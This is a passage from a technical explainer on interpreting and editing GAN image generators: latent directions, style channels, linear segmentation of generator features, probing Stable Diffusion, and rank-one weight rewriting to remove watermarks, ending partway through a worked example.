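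The same method can repair defects. After labelling 4,000 badly generated faces, the researchers found a "quality" direction and repaired some faces by moving along it, without looking for artifact units. But moving too far along any direction causes unwanted changes. The gender edit, for example, eventually produces a different person.

### Directions without labels

InterFaceGAN needs a classifier or a set of labels for every attribute. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) instead finds the directions in which w varies most. It converts a million random vectors z into w and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest spread, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and so on. This takes about two minutes for StyleGAN2. A person then tries the directions with sliders and names the useful ones.

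The first 20 components contain all the large changes in shape and viewpoint, and the first 100 account for 85% of the variance. Many components change several attributes at once. One of the strongest face components turns the head and changes the person's gender, but when Härkönen and colleagues applied it only to the first three layers, it mostly turned the head.

Other side effects remained even when edits were limited to certain layers. For example, making a car look sportier tends to put it on an open road, as in an advertisement. The effect of an edit can also depend on the starting image. A "wrinkles" direction ages adults but barely changes children, much as doors appear on walls but not in the sky.

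Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, find directions from the generator's weights, without generating any images. Their method is known as SeFa. The first layer of a Progressive GAN begins by computing y = Az + b. Moving z by αn changes y by αAn, whatever the value of z. They look for the direction that makes this change as large as possible:

maximize ‖An‖² with nᵀn = 1

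The solutions satisfy AᵀAn = λn, so they are eigenvectors of AᵀA. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue λ equals ‖An‖², so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the next best has the second largest, and so on. If A multiplied one number by 3 and another by 1, the eigenvalues would be 9 and 1, and the best direction would change only the first number. For StyleGAN, Shen and Zhou form A by stacking the matrices that turn w into styles in the layers they want to edit. The calculation takes less than a second.

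A direction that strongly affects the weights' output may not be useful for editing images. Among the top 50 directions for the first two layers of a church generator, people found only 15 with an obvious effect on the picture. For a Progressive GAN trained on faces, SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses. The closest was the gender direction, which raised the "male" score by 0.55 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou explain that adding glasses is too small a change to rank highly.

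In *OptGAN*, Zhang and Schomaker (2022) point out that SeFa is roughly principal component analysis on the weights, while GANSpace applies it to latent vectors. They argue that the two methods give almost the same directions if GANSpace has enough samples. This makes sense where a layer receives z directly, because z varies equally in all directions, so y varies most in the directions that A stretches most. In W the results can differ, because GANSpace measures how much w varies, while SeFa measures how strongly the styles respond to changes in w. When Shen and Zhou compared the methods on StyleGAN faces, people preferred SeFa's edits 59% of the time.

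### Which layers control layout, objects and colour

GANSpace's direction for rotating the head worked best in the first three layers. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, had already studied the roles of layers in generating indoor scenes. They trained a StyleGAN on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms together, and found directions with linear classifiers, much as InterFaceGAN does.

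A boundary between two groups of latent vectors doesn't prove that the generator can draw the attribute. In a bedroom generator, the classifier for "railroad" was right 72.3% of the time, although railroads have no place in bedrooms. Yang and colleagues therefore moved 1,000 latent vectors along each direction and measured how much the attribute's score rose:

Δs = average of max(F(G(z + λn)) − F(G(z)), 0)

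F is an image classifier's score, and the step size λ is 2. The formula counts a fall in the score as zero, so even random changes give a positive result. This makes the formula better for ranking directions than for proving that any one of them works.

The researchers then edited a few layers at a time. They also asked 20 people to choose the best group of layers for each kind of edit. The grid sizes follow from the generator's design, which has two layers at each size:

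| Layers | Grid | Main effect | People who chose these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 4×4 | layout | 95% |
| 2–5 | 8×8 and 16×16 | objects | 90% |
| 6–11 | 32×32 to 128×128 | attributes such as indoor lighting | 85% |
| 12–13 | 256×256 | colour scheme | 75% |

Objects change most easily at the 8×8 and 16×16 grid sizes, where dissection found the most object units in Progressive GANs. When Yang and colleagues moved images of living rooms towards "bedroom", sofas turned into beds and pillows, but a lamp stayed in place.

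The choice of layers can matter more than the choice of direction. When the researchers applied directions for layout, objects, lighting and colour to layers 0–1, all four changed only the layout. The lighting direction also changed the furniture when they applied it to every layer, but it changed only the lighting when they applied it to layers 6–11 alone. Their layout measure uses the corner where two walls meet, so it doesn't work for outdoor scenes. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) reports a similar division across the layers of a StyleGAN trained on images with known shape, gloss, colour and lighting.

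### How cleanly single numbers match attributes

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu and colleagues compared the four spaces by testing how well their individual numbers correspond to attributes. They generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with classifiers for 31 attributes such as smiling and grey hair, and trained models to predict each attribute from the latent numbers. They then gave each space three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each number relates to only one attribute, completeness is high if each attribute relates to only one number, and informativeness is high if the predictions are accurate.

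| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W+ needed a separate test with a different random w in each layer. The resulting faces looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. In this test, W+ scored 0.54 for disentanglement and S scored 0.63. S scored 0.75 in the main test, so the W+ score shouldn't be ranked with those for Z and W.

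These scores favour style channels partly because they rate each number separately. Random vectors in Z spread equally in all directions, so its coordinate axes are no better than random directions, as Härkönen and colleagues note. InterFaceGAN's directions combine all 512 numbers, and the scores don't measure how clean such combinations are. Z or W can therefore score low and still contain good directions, but an editor has to search for them.

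*Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) gives some support for this. It uses gradients to steer a StyleGAN2 latent vector towards a chosen property of an iris. Edits in Z and W did not differ significantly in image quality or in how well they preserved the eye's identity, but edits in W reached the target sooner.

### Finding the region that a channel changes

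Wu and colleagues use gradient maps to find which part of an image a style channel affects. A gradient map shows how much each part of the image would change if the channel's value changed slightly. Dissection instead records where a unit is active, which may not be where it affects the image.

The researchers calculate each map on a 32×32 grid and compare it with the regions that a segmentation network finds. For each region M, such as the hair, they keep the cells with the strongest gradients, as many as there are cells in M. The overlap score is:

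overlap = cells in both regions / (cells in M)²

Squaring the region's area in the denominator favours precise matches in small regions. If half of a 20-cell mouth overlaps with the gradient map, the score is 10/400 = 0.025, while half of a 200-cell region of hair scores 100/40,000 = 0.0025. A channel counts as local if the same kind of region scores highest in most of 1,000 images and no other kind scores highest more than half as often as that one.

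| Generator | Channels tested | Local channels | Share | Most common region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% | clothes |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% | windows |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% | beds |

These counts leave out the channels that convert feature maps into colours, none of which had a local effect. Some of the others allow very fine control, with separate channels for whether an ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring.

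The high share for faces may be partly because the people who prepared the photographs lined up the faces, so eyes and mouths are always in about the same place. Härkönen and colleagues give this alignment as the reason they found no component that shifts a face sideways. It also means that a channel that changed a fixed spot near the bottom of every picture could count as a mouth channel. Beds vary in position, so a bed channel has to change the picture wherever the bed is.

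The counting rule also favors portraits over bedrooms. Almost every portrait has hair and a mouth, but if most bedrooms have no painting, a channel that affects only paintings can't match one in most pictures. The bedroom generator also makes much smaller images (128×128 pixels). The low count therefore doesn't prove that channels separate objects less well in scenes. Training a generator on randomly shifted faces would help show how much the alignment matters.

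In *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025) found that style channels also match particular movements of monkeys' mouths and eyes. They too moved the eyes and mouth in each training image to standard positions, so their result doesn't settle the question.

Even a local channel may have no clear meaning. Wu and colleagues inspected the ten most local channels for each region by eye and judged all ten meaningful for eyebrows, but only four for ears and four for the neck.

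### A channel for grey hair but none for youth

To find a channel for a particular attribute, Wu and colleagues compare example images with the average image. For each example, they calculate how many standard deviations each style lies above or below its average. They then rank the channels by:

θ = |mean of these deviations| / standard deviation of these deviations

If a style in portraits with grey hair is on average 2 standard deviations above normal, with a spread of 0.5, θ is 2/0.5 = 4. If the style is high in some of these portraits and normal in others, the spread might be 2, and θ would be only 1.

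The researchers tested 26 attributes with 1,000 examples each and inspected the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of them the top-ranked channel did so. Grey hair had a single channel, while bangs had several, each producing a different hairstyle. Finding a channel often takes only 10 to 30 examples, whereas InterFaceGAN uses about 20,000. The count of 16 is slightly high because it includes earrings, whose channel also affects gender according to the researchers' own list.

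Wu and colleagues found no such channel for the other 10 attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". They explain that these attributes depend on several visible features. Looking young, for example, depends on wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, each of which has its own channels, so an editor has to change several channels at once. This doesn't explain all 10 cases, because the gradient maps had already revealed channels for arched and bushy eyebrows, which the attribute search missed.

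Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, later found a channel for "young" by calculating how a classifier's output responds to each style. The channel changes wrinkles but not the hair or eyebrows, so it only partly controls apparent age. For smiles, changing several channels of one layer together increased the intended change from 5.67 to 7.80 on their scale and raised the ratio of intended to unintended change from 8.42 to 8.88. For gender, the ratio fell from 4.54 to 4.39.

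A direction may not fully capture youth either. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) fitted linear classifiers to the style channels of StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator. The classifiers performed worse for youth, possibly because youth doesn't vary along a straight line in that space.

### Measuring the side effects of an edit

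Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency to compare the side effects of different editing methods. They edit each image until a classifier's output for the target attribute, such as grey hair, has changed by a set amount. They then measure how much the outputs for all other attributes have changed:

mean Attribute Dependency = average of |Δl| / σ

Here Δl is the change in the classifier's raw output for one of the other attributes, σ is how much that output normally varies between images, and the average is over attributes and images. If an edit to hair colour changed two other attributes by 0.1σ and 0.3σ, the result would be 0.2. A lower value means fewer side effects. Every method needs the same target change, because otherwise a weak edit would seem cleaner than a strong one.

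The comparison tested edits to gender, grey hair and lipstick on 3,000 images. For all three edits, and at every strength tested, changing single channels affected other attributes less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN did. It also changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face-recognition network. In the example pictures, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick edit changed the lightness of the face.

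The result is consistent, but the choice of attributes favors single channels. All three are among the 16 attributes for which the researchers had already found a clean channel by hand. The comparison provides little evidence about age, for which they found no clean channel.

The classifiers are another weakness, because they were trained on photographs in which attributes are correlated. The lipstick classifier may give a negative result for a man who is clearly wearing lipstick. Wu and colleagues therefore use only the size of the change in its output, which followed the visible change better. But if the output of the "young" classifier depends partly on grey hair, an edit that changes only the hair will still be counted as having a side effect. The measure can also miss changes to the background if no classifier covers it.

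### What directions can do that channels can't

Turning a head moves the eyes, nose, hair and ears together. GANSpace and InterFaceGAN both found directions that do this, but no single channel is known to. The local channels are mostly in the middle layers, while the first layers control layout. Wu and colleagues also did not include pose among the attributes they tested. They suggest looking next for directions that combine several style channels.

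Neither single channels nor latent directions let an editor choose where in the image a change occurs. A channel that changes the windows of a bedroom can affect every window, whereas forcing units at chosen locations can change just one.

To edit photographs, Wu and colleagues searched W, W+ and S for latent numbers that reproduce them. Reconstructions were most accurate in S, followed by W+ and then W, but the order was reversed for how natural the edits looked. A search in S can set all 9,088 styles freely, so it can match the photograph with combinations that the generator would never produce on its own. Starting from an encoder network's estimate and refining it for only 50 steps gave both good reconstructions and natural-looking edits.

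Both kinds of control are still in use. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* shows examples of GANSpace edits working on its new generator, so at least some directions carry over to a very different architecture. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, use single style channels from StyleGAN2 to control a diffusion model, which reproduces photographs more faithfully. Because many channels have similar effects, they group them and then have a vision-language model or a person discard those without a clear meaning. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses sliders for a diffusion model instead of GANSpace because its controls had to have names that people can understand, and many GANSpace directions still mix several attributes.

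## Reading object outlines from a generator's features

A single unit gives only a coarse outline of an object, but researchers get much sharper outlines by combining units from many layers. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that a simple weighted sum of the features at each pixel is enough to outline hair, beds or trees, even though the generator was trained without labels.

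### One row of weights for each class

The researchers record the featuremap of every layer except the last, which outputs the finished image. They enlarge each featuremap to the size of the image, as in dissection, and stack the results. Each pixel then has one long vector X, with a number for every channel of every layer. For each class k there is a row of weights T_k of the same length, and the score of the class at that pixel is:

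S_k = T_k · X = sum over all channels of (weight × value)

The pixel receives the class with the highest score. For a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, X has 5,568 numbers and there are 15 classes, so the extractor has 15 × 5,568 = 83,520 weights. It applies the same weights at every pixel and classifies each pixel without using its neighbours.

Here is an example with two classes, tree and sky, and three channels. The first two channels come from a coarse layer and the third from a fine one. The tree row is (2, −1, 0) and the sky row is (−1, 1, 1).

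| Pixel | X | Tree score | Sky score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside the tree | (3, 1, 0) | 6 − 1 + 0 = 5 | −3 + 1 + 0 = −2 | tree |
| in the sky | (1, 4, 2) | 2 − 4 + 0 = −2 | −1 + 4 + 2 = 5 | sky |
| halfway, fine channel at 0 | (2, 2.5, 0) | 4 − 2.5 + 0 = 1.5 | −2 + 2.5 + 0 = 0.5 | tree |
| halfway, fine channel at 2 | (2, 2.5, 2) | 4 − 2.5 + 0 = 1.5 | −2 + 2.5 + 2 = 2.5 | sky |

The coarse channels change gradually between the tree and the sky, so they show only roughly where the border is. The fine channel has its own value at each pixel and determines where the border runs. The extractor can therefore draw sharp outlines even though much of its information about objects comes from small grids.

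Multiplying each featuremap by its weights and then enlarging the scores gives the same answer as enlarging the featuremaps first, because enlarging only takes weighted averages. It also uses much less memory, since there are far fewer classes than channels.

To learn the weights, the researchers need a correct class Y for each pixel. They minimize the average over pixels of:

log(Σ exp(S_k)) − S_Y

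This is close to zero when the correct class has by far the highest score. For the first pixel in the table, it is 0.001 if the correct class is tree and 7.001 if it is sky.

Doubling all the numbers in X doubles every score and doesn't change which class scores highest, so the predicted class depends only on the direction of X. Each class therefore occupies a cone with its tip at the origin, and the boundaries between cones are flat.

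### How much a more complex extractor adds

Xu and Zheng tested Progressive GANs, StyleGANs and StyleGAN2s that generate faces, bedrooms and churches. They trained a separate extractor for each generator on 51,200 generated images and tested it on another 10,000. Existing segmentation networks supplied the correct classes in both sets.

They also trained two nonlinear extractors. The better one processes each featuremap with three convolutional layers, which lets it combine channels in more complicated ways and use neighbouring locations. If the outlines were hidden in a complicated form, it should do much better than weighted sums. The scores are mean IoU, the average IoU over all classes:

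| Generator | Images | Linear | Better nonlinear | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | faces | 65.5% | 66.5% | 1.6% |
| Progressive GAN | bedrooms | 33.2% | 34.3% | 3.2% |
| Progressive GAN | churches | 51.3% | 53.0% | 3.2% |
| StyleGAN | faces | 69.1% | 70.5% | 1.9% |
| StyleGAN | bedrooms | 39.9% | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| StyleGAN | churches | 35.4% | 37.8% | 6.3% |
| StyleGAN2 | faces | 79.7% | 81.0% | 1.7% |
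| StyleGAN2 | bedrooms | 53.9% | 55.8% | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2 | churches | 37.7% | 38.7% | 2.6% |

The linear extractor comes within 3.5% of the nonlinear one in seven cases and within 8% in the other two. Some of the gap may arise because the linear extractor can't use neighbouring locations.

Scores vary widely between classes. On StyleGAN2 faces, the linear extractor scores 95.9% for skin and the nonlinear one 97.0%, but for earrings the scores are 22.8% and 34.0%. Both do poorly on hats, at 11.1% and 12.9%, so a more complex extractor barely helps there. Hats are rare in the training photographs, and Xu and Zheng suspect that the generator itself represents them poorly.

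The table's rows are not a fair ranking of generators. For bedrooms and churches, the researchers kept only classes for which at least one extractor exceeded 10%, which left six church classes for the Progressive GAN and 11 for StyleGAN2. The Progressive GAN has the higher average, but it scores only 44.6% for trees, compared with 76.3% for StyleGAN2. All the scores measure agreement with a segmentation network, so an extractor gets credit for reproducing that network's mistakes.

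Xu and Zheng also trained the extractor to produce an outline from each layer as well as from the sum. The layers near the middle were often the most informative, and dissection also found the most object units there. The outlines became finer towards the output.

### Learning outlines from one to 40 labelled images

Because the extractor is so simple, it needs few examples. Xu and Zheng retrained it for StyleGAN2 with between one and 16 labelled images, five times for each number:

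| Labelled images | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 21.5% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 36.5% | 24.2% |
| 8 | 68.4% | 38.6% | 26.3% |
| 16 | 70.2% | 42.2% | 27.7% |
| 51,200 | 79.7% | 53.9% | 37.7% |

With 16 images, the face extractor reaches 88.1% of its full performance (70.2 versus 79.7). The bedroom extractor reaches 78.3% and the church extractor 73.5%, perhaps because scenes vary more than faces and a small sample may miss some objects.

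These extractors work only on generated images, since a photograph has no feature maps. To segment photographs, Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021), in *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*, searched for a latent vector that reproduces each photograph, then used the features that StyleGAN2 computes from that vector. A small convolutional network trained on a single labelled face divided photographs of faces into 10 classes with a weighted IoU of 77.9%. An ordinary segmentation network needed about 150 labelled faces to match this. With 10 labelled faces, the small network's score rose to 85.2%, comparable to the ordinary network's score with about 500.

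Weighted IoU counts each class in proportion to its area, so a high score can hide failures on small or variable parts. The 10-label version scored 90.0% for the face but only 27.0% for ears and 23.6% for clothes.

Tritrong and colleagues also tried a linear classifier trained on one labelled face. It scored 74.0%, almost the same as a network with two hidden layers (74.1%) and not far below the best convolutional network. This supports Xu and Zheng's result with a different test, on photographs instead of generated images.

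Searching for a latent vector is slow, and it fails when the photograph is unlike the generator's images. Tritrong and colleagues therefore generated 5,000 faces, labelled them with the 10-label network, and trained an ordinary segmentation network on the labelled faces. The new network can process a photograph without the generator, and it scored 84.5%, nearly as much as the network that labelled its training images.

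*DatasetGAN* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2021) used the same idea to produce large labelled datasets. One person labelled 16 generated faces in great detail, taking about 19 minutes per face. Ten small classifiers then learned to label pixels from StyleGAN's features and voted on each pixel's label. The researchers generated 10,000 images, discarded the 10% on which the classifiers disagreed most, and trained a segmentation network on the rest.

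On photographs, this network scored 70.0% for eight face parts. With 16 labelled cars, it scored 45.6% for 12 car parts. The best alternative with equally few labels scored 65.5% on faces and 34.8% on cars. Every method trained the same kind of segmentation network, so the differences come from the training data and procedure. With 25 labelled cars, the method did about as well as ordinary training on 2,600.

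The method fails on thin parts, such as whiskers and wrinkles, and on parts without a visible edge, such as a cat's neck. It also can't recover an outline that the generator doesn't draw. For example, the generator drew birds' legs so blurrily that the person labelling them could hardly see them.

In *Self-Supervised One-Shot Learning for Automatic Segmentation of StyleGAN Images*, Manerikar and Kak (2023) address the risk of overfitting thousands of features to a single labelled image. They first compress the features by clustering them without labels. This raised weighted IoU by an average of 1.02% over earlier methods that use few labels, and made segmentation 4.5 times faster.

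### Finding the parts without any labels

If the features of each class formed a compact cluster, a standard clustering method could find the classes by itself. Xu, Zhang and Hu tested this on StyleGAN2 faces in *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (2022). They averaged the features of each class and assigned every pixel to the class with the nearest average. The mean IoU was 49.6%, compared with 82.7% for a linear classifier. So flat boundaries separate the classes well, but the classes aren't compact. Similarly, a straight line can separate two long, parallel strips of points even though the ends of each strip are far from its centre.

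Their method, KLiSH, uses these boundaries instead of the distances. It starts with many small clusters and trains a linear classifier to separate each one from the others. It then merges the cluster that is hardest to separate with the one that overlaps most with its classifier's results, and repeats the process. A person decides when to stop and names the remaining clusters. For StyleGAN2 faces, Xu and colleagues stopped at 26 clusters.

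They then trained a segmentation network on generated images with these labels and tested it on photographs of faces. They compared its score with those of the methods that use labels:

| Method | Labelled images | Classes | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLiSH | 0 | 15 | 47.2% |
| Linear extractor | 1 | 15 | 47.1% |
| Linear extractor | 10 | 15 | 58.5% |
| Repurposing GANs | 10 | 9 | 68.0% |
| DatasetGAN | 16 | 8 | 70.0% |

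KLiSH performs as well as the linear extractor trained on one labelled image. KLiSH learned without labels, although the researchers used 100 labelled photographs to match its clusters to class names for the test. It scored zero for hats and earrings.

The lower rows look much better partly because they have fewer classes. Leaving out hats, earrings and eyeglasses raises the average for the linear extractor with 10 images from 58.5% to 70.5%. The table therefore doesn't show that the more complex classifiers are better.

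### Whether the generator uses what researchers can read

A large enough segmentation network could always extract the outlines from the features, because it could finish drawing the picture as the generator's later layers do and then segment it. The linear extractor shows that a weighted sum of the features is enough.

The generator itself doesn't necessarily use this sum. Suppose two units always have the same value, 1 where there is a tree and 0 elsewhere, but the later layers use only the first unit to draw trees. An extractor could put all its weight on the second unit and outline every tree perfectly. Setting that unit to zero would make the extractor miss the trees, but the generator would still draw them.

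With thousands of related channels, many different sets of weights can give nearly the same outlines, and training picks one of them for its accuracy. Ablating units tests their effect directly, but it doesn't show whether the extractor's combination of units is the one that matters.

### Searching for an image with a given outline

Xu and Zheng also used the extractor to edit images. The user redraws an outline, for example to remove a person's hair, and the program adjusts the latent vector in 50 small steps so that the extractor's outline comes closer to the drawing. Small penalties keep the latent vector near its starting point and near zero. Editing with strokes of colour tended only to lighten the hair, while the outline method could remove it. Edits that involved hats and eyeglasses came out worse.

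In a second experiment, they generated new images to match a given outline. The program first chose the best of 10 random faces, or of 100 random bedrooms or churches, and then adjusted its latent vector. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with an ordinary segmentation network in place of the extractor. They used 100 target outlines, made 10 images for each, and measured the mean IoU between the target and the result:

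| Outline in the search comes from | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor, 8 labelled images | 39.4% | 21.7% | 19.6% |
| Extractor, 16 labelled images | 40.0% | 22.3% | 20.4% |
| Segmentation network | 34.3% | 17.3% | 23.1% |

The extractor did better for faces and bedrooms, even though the segmentation network also measured the results, which favored the search that used that network. For editing, Xu and Zheng suggest that this search is harder because it has to trace the effect of each change back through the whole segmentation network. Part of the match comes from choosing a good starting image, so the scores don't measure the effect of the adjustments alone.

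These experiments are useful for editing, but they don't show that the generator uses the outline information present in its features. The search changes the latent vector, which can change every feature in every layer. The extractor only measures how close the result is to the target. A segmentation network outside the generator can do the same job, even though the generator doesn't use that network's features.

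A direct test would keep the latent vector fixed and change one layer's features along the extractor's direction, for example to add hair at chosen pixels. If the later layers then drew hair there, and equally large changes in random directions did not produce it, that would show that the direction affects whether the generator draws hair.

### Moving an object inside Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, ran an experiment of this kind on Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text. They first trained linear classifiers to separate the main object from the background, using the outputs of the model's self-attention layers, which combine information from all over the image. They trained the classifiers on 246 images and tested them on 371, using labels from a separate network that outlined the main object in each finished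 image.

They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The average was 0.85 at the last of 15 denoising steps, equivalent to an IoU of about 0.74. Because a classifier with many features can sometimes find a pattern by chance, they also tested a copy of the model with random weights, where the best result was 0.30.

The outline appears early, with a Dice coefficient of 0.84 at step 5, when the image still looked like noise to a person. The compressed image that the model was denoising did not yet contain a readable outline, since a classifier on the network that decodes it scored only 0.15.

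To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted each object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps, they altered the activations until the classifier's output matched the shifted outline. They kept the text, the starting noise and the model's weights the same. Across 1,851 altered images, the median Dice coefficient between the shifted outline and the object that appeared was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the null baseline.

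Random damage to the activations could spoil the object but would be unlikely to move it to the chosen place, so the result is good evidence that the altered features help determine where the object goes. However, this result is for Stable Diffusion, and GAN generators still need to be tested separately.

The same changes no longer moved the object effectively at late steps, even though the classifiers predicted its outline most accurately there.

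### Outlines from newer diffusion models

A diffusion model takes a noisy image as input, so researchers can add noise to a photograph and read the features directly, without searching for a latent vector as they must with a GAN. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) compares a diffusion transformer called DDT with a version whose encoder has no residual connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. It reads the features with linear classifiers on three collections of labelled photographs, using the layers and noise levels that work best.

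Removing the shortcuts raised mean IoU by about 6 points on VOC2012, a set of photographs of common objects. On two sets of more complex scenes, the gains from a single layer were smaller, and in one case the score fell by 0.3 points. When the classifier combined several layers, the version without shortcuts scored highest on all three sets. As in GANs, different layers hold different information about an outline.

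Some diffusion models also produce outlines without an extra classifier. *Seg4Diff* (2025) examines text-to-image transformers, in which attention links each word of the prompt to regions of the image. In one block, these links outline the named objects well. A little extra training on images with marked objects improved both the outlines and the generated images. This suggests that grouping pixels by object helps the model generate images, though the training may have improved them in other ways.

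*Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) extends the method beyond photographs by applying linear classifiers to the features of a diffusion model for LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. After 30 training steps, the classifiers reached a mean IoU of about 0.36 to 0.65, compared with about 0.08 when random numbers replaced the features. This quick check trains and tests on the same sample, so it measures how easily the features separate the classes, not how well the classifiers would work on a new scan.

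## Removing watermarks by rewriting one layer's weights

A StyleGAN2 trained on church photographs sometimes produces images with watermarks, either transparent text across the middle or text along the bottom. They resemble the marks on stock photos, some of which are in the training set. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues removed these watermarks by changing the weights of one layer, and compared the result with ablation.

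Some real photographs contain watermarks, so a generator that draws them about as often is imitating its data correctly, whereas the stains and smears in the artifact experiments are failures of training. FID is therefore a poor measure of a repair, since a generator that never drew watermarks could score slightly worse. The obvious alternative to rewriting weights is to find and remove every watermark in the 126,000 church photographs of LSUN, then train a new generator.

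### Switching off the watermark units

Bau and colleagues first tried ablation. They marked the text by hand in ten generated images and scored each unit by how strongly it was active there:

score of unit i = average of k_i² / σ_i² over the marked locations

Here k_i is the unit's value at a location and σ_i² is its usual variance. A unit with a σ of 2 and a value of 6 on the text scores 36/4 = 9. In his 2020 talk, Bau shows two of the watermark units, 304 and 234 in layer5.

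Zeroing the 30 highest-scoring units removed the text in the middle of the pictures but left some at the bottom. Zeroing 60 removed a little more but also began to distort the churches. The researchers wanted a change that affected the text and little else.

### A layer as a memory

An earlier section described a convolutional layer as a set of weighted sums, in which each output location combines numbers from nine neighbouring input locations. Equivalently, each input location contributes a 3×3 pattern of features to the output, and the layer adds these patterns together where they overlap.

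In this second description, the numbers at one input location are a key, k, and the pattern that the location sends out is a value, v. For a layer that turns 512 channels into 256, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304. The layer's weights form a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and the pattern is:

v = Wk

The layer is the same, with its 1,179,648 weights arranged differently. This arrangement lets us ask which value the layer produces for a particular key, such as the key at a location with watermark text. Bau and colleagues found that a key from one picture closely matches keys at similar places in other pictures, so changing the value for one key should change all those places.

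Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson independently described matrices as memories of this kind in the 1970s. The simplest case has keys of length 1 that are all at right angles to each other. The matrix is then a sum with one term for each pair:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₁ gives exactly v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and every other product is 0. But at most 512 keys of 512 numbers each can be at right angles to one another, and the keys in a trained generator are not all at right angles. Kohonen therefore chose the matrix that minimizes the total squared error over all pairs.

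### Deriving the update

Let K be a matrix with the old keys as its columns, and V a matrix with their values as its columns. Bau and colleagues assume that the trained weights W₀ minimize ‖V − WK‖², the total squared error. By a standard result on least squares, W₀ then satisfies:

W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ

They want new weights W₁ that give the key k* a new value v*, while keeping the error on the old pairs as small as possible:

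minimize ‖V − W₁K‖² subject to W₁k* = v*

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, work through the solution step by step. They add the constraint to half of the squared error, with a vector of unknown multipliers Λ:

L = ½‖W₁K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W₁k* − v*)

At the minimum, a slight change in any weight leaves L the same. Setting the derivative with respect to W₁ to zero gives:

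W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W₀ removes VKᵀ, and with it all the old values. Writing C for KKᵀ leaves:

(W₁ − W₀)C = Λk*ᵀ

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Only Λ is still unknown. Because W₁k* has to equal v*, it must be:

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Size in the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| k* | the key whose value will change | 512 |
| v* | its new value | 2,304 |
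| W₀ and W₁ | the weights before and after | 2,304 × 512 |
| C | how strong each channel is over the old keys, and which channels are strong together | 512 × 512 |
| C⁻¹k* | the direction of the update | 512 |
| Λ | how far each number in the value moves | 2,304 |

The update is one column vector times one row vector, so it has rank one, and each of its rows is a multiple of C⁻¹k*. Calling this direction d, the change in the output for any key k is:

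W₁k − W₀k = Λ(dᵀk)

The product dᵀk is a single number that measures how strongly the edit applies to the key k. It is large for keys like k* and zero for keys at right angles to d, whose values therefore don't change.

The direction depends on k* and C, which both come from the keys. The new value v* affects only Λ, so replacing a watermark with leaves instead of blank wall would change Λ but not the direction. On the project page, Bau and colleagues compare the direction to a line of memory that a user can overwrite with anything. They can compute C once for each layer and reuse it for every edit.

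The update does not require the derivation's assumption that W₀ is the best possible memory for its pairs. GAN training never directly minimizes the memory's error, but minimizing the total change in the outputs for the old keys, ‖(W₁ − W₀)K‖², under the same constraint gives the same formula for any W₀. A successful edit is therefore evidence that keys correspond to meaningful parts of a picture, but not that training turned the layer into an optimal memory.

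### An example with two keys

Suppose a layer has only two input channels and stores two keys, k₁ = (1, 0) for text and k₂ = (1, 1) for a wall. Each key's value is a single number, 3 for text and 5 for the wall. The weights W₀ = (3, 2) store both exactly, since 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3 and 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

The matrix C is the sum of k₁k₁ᵀ and k₂k₂ᵀ. Its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the rows of its inverse are (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The direction for changing the text is therefore:

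C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −1)

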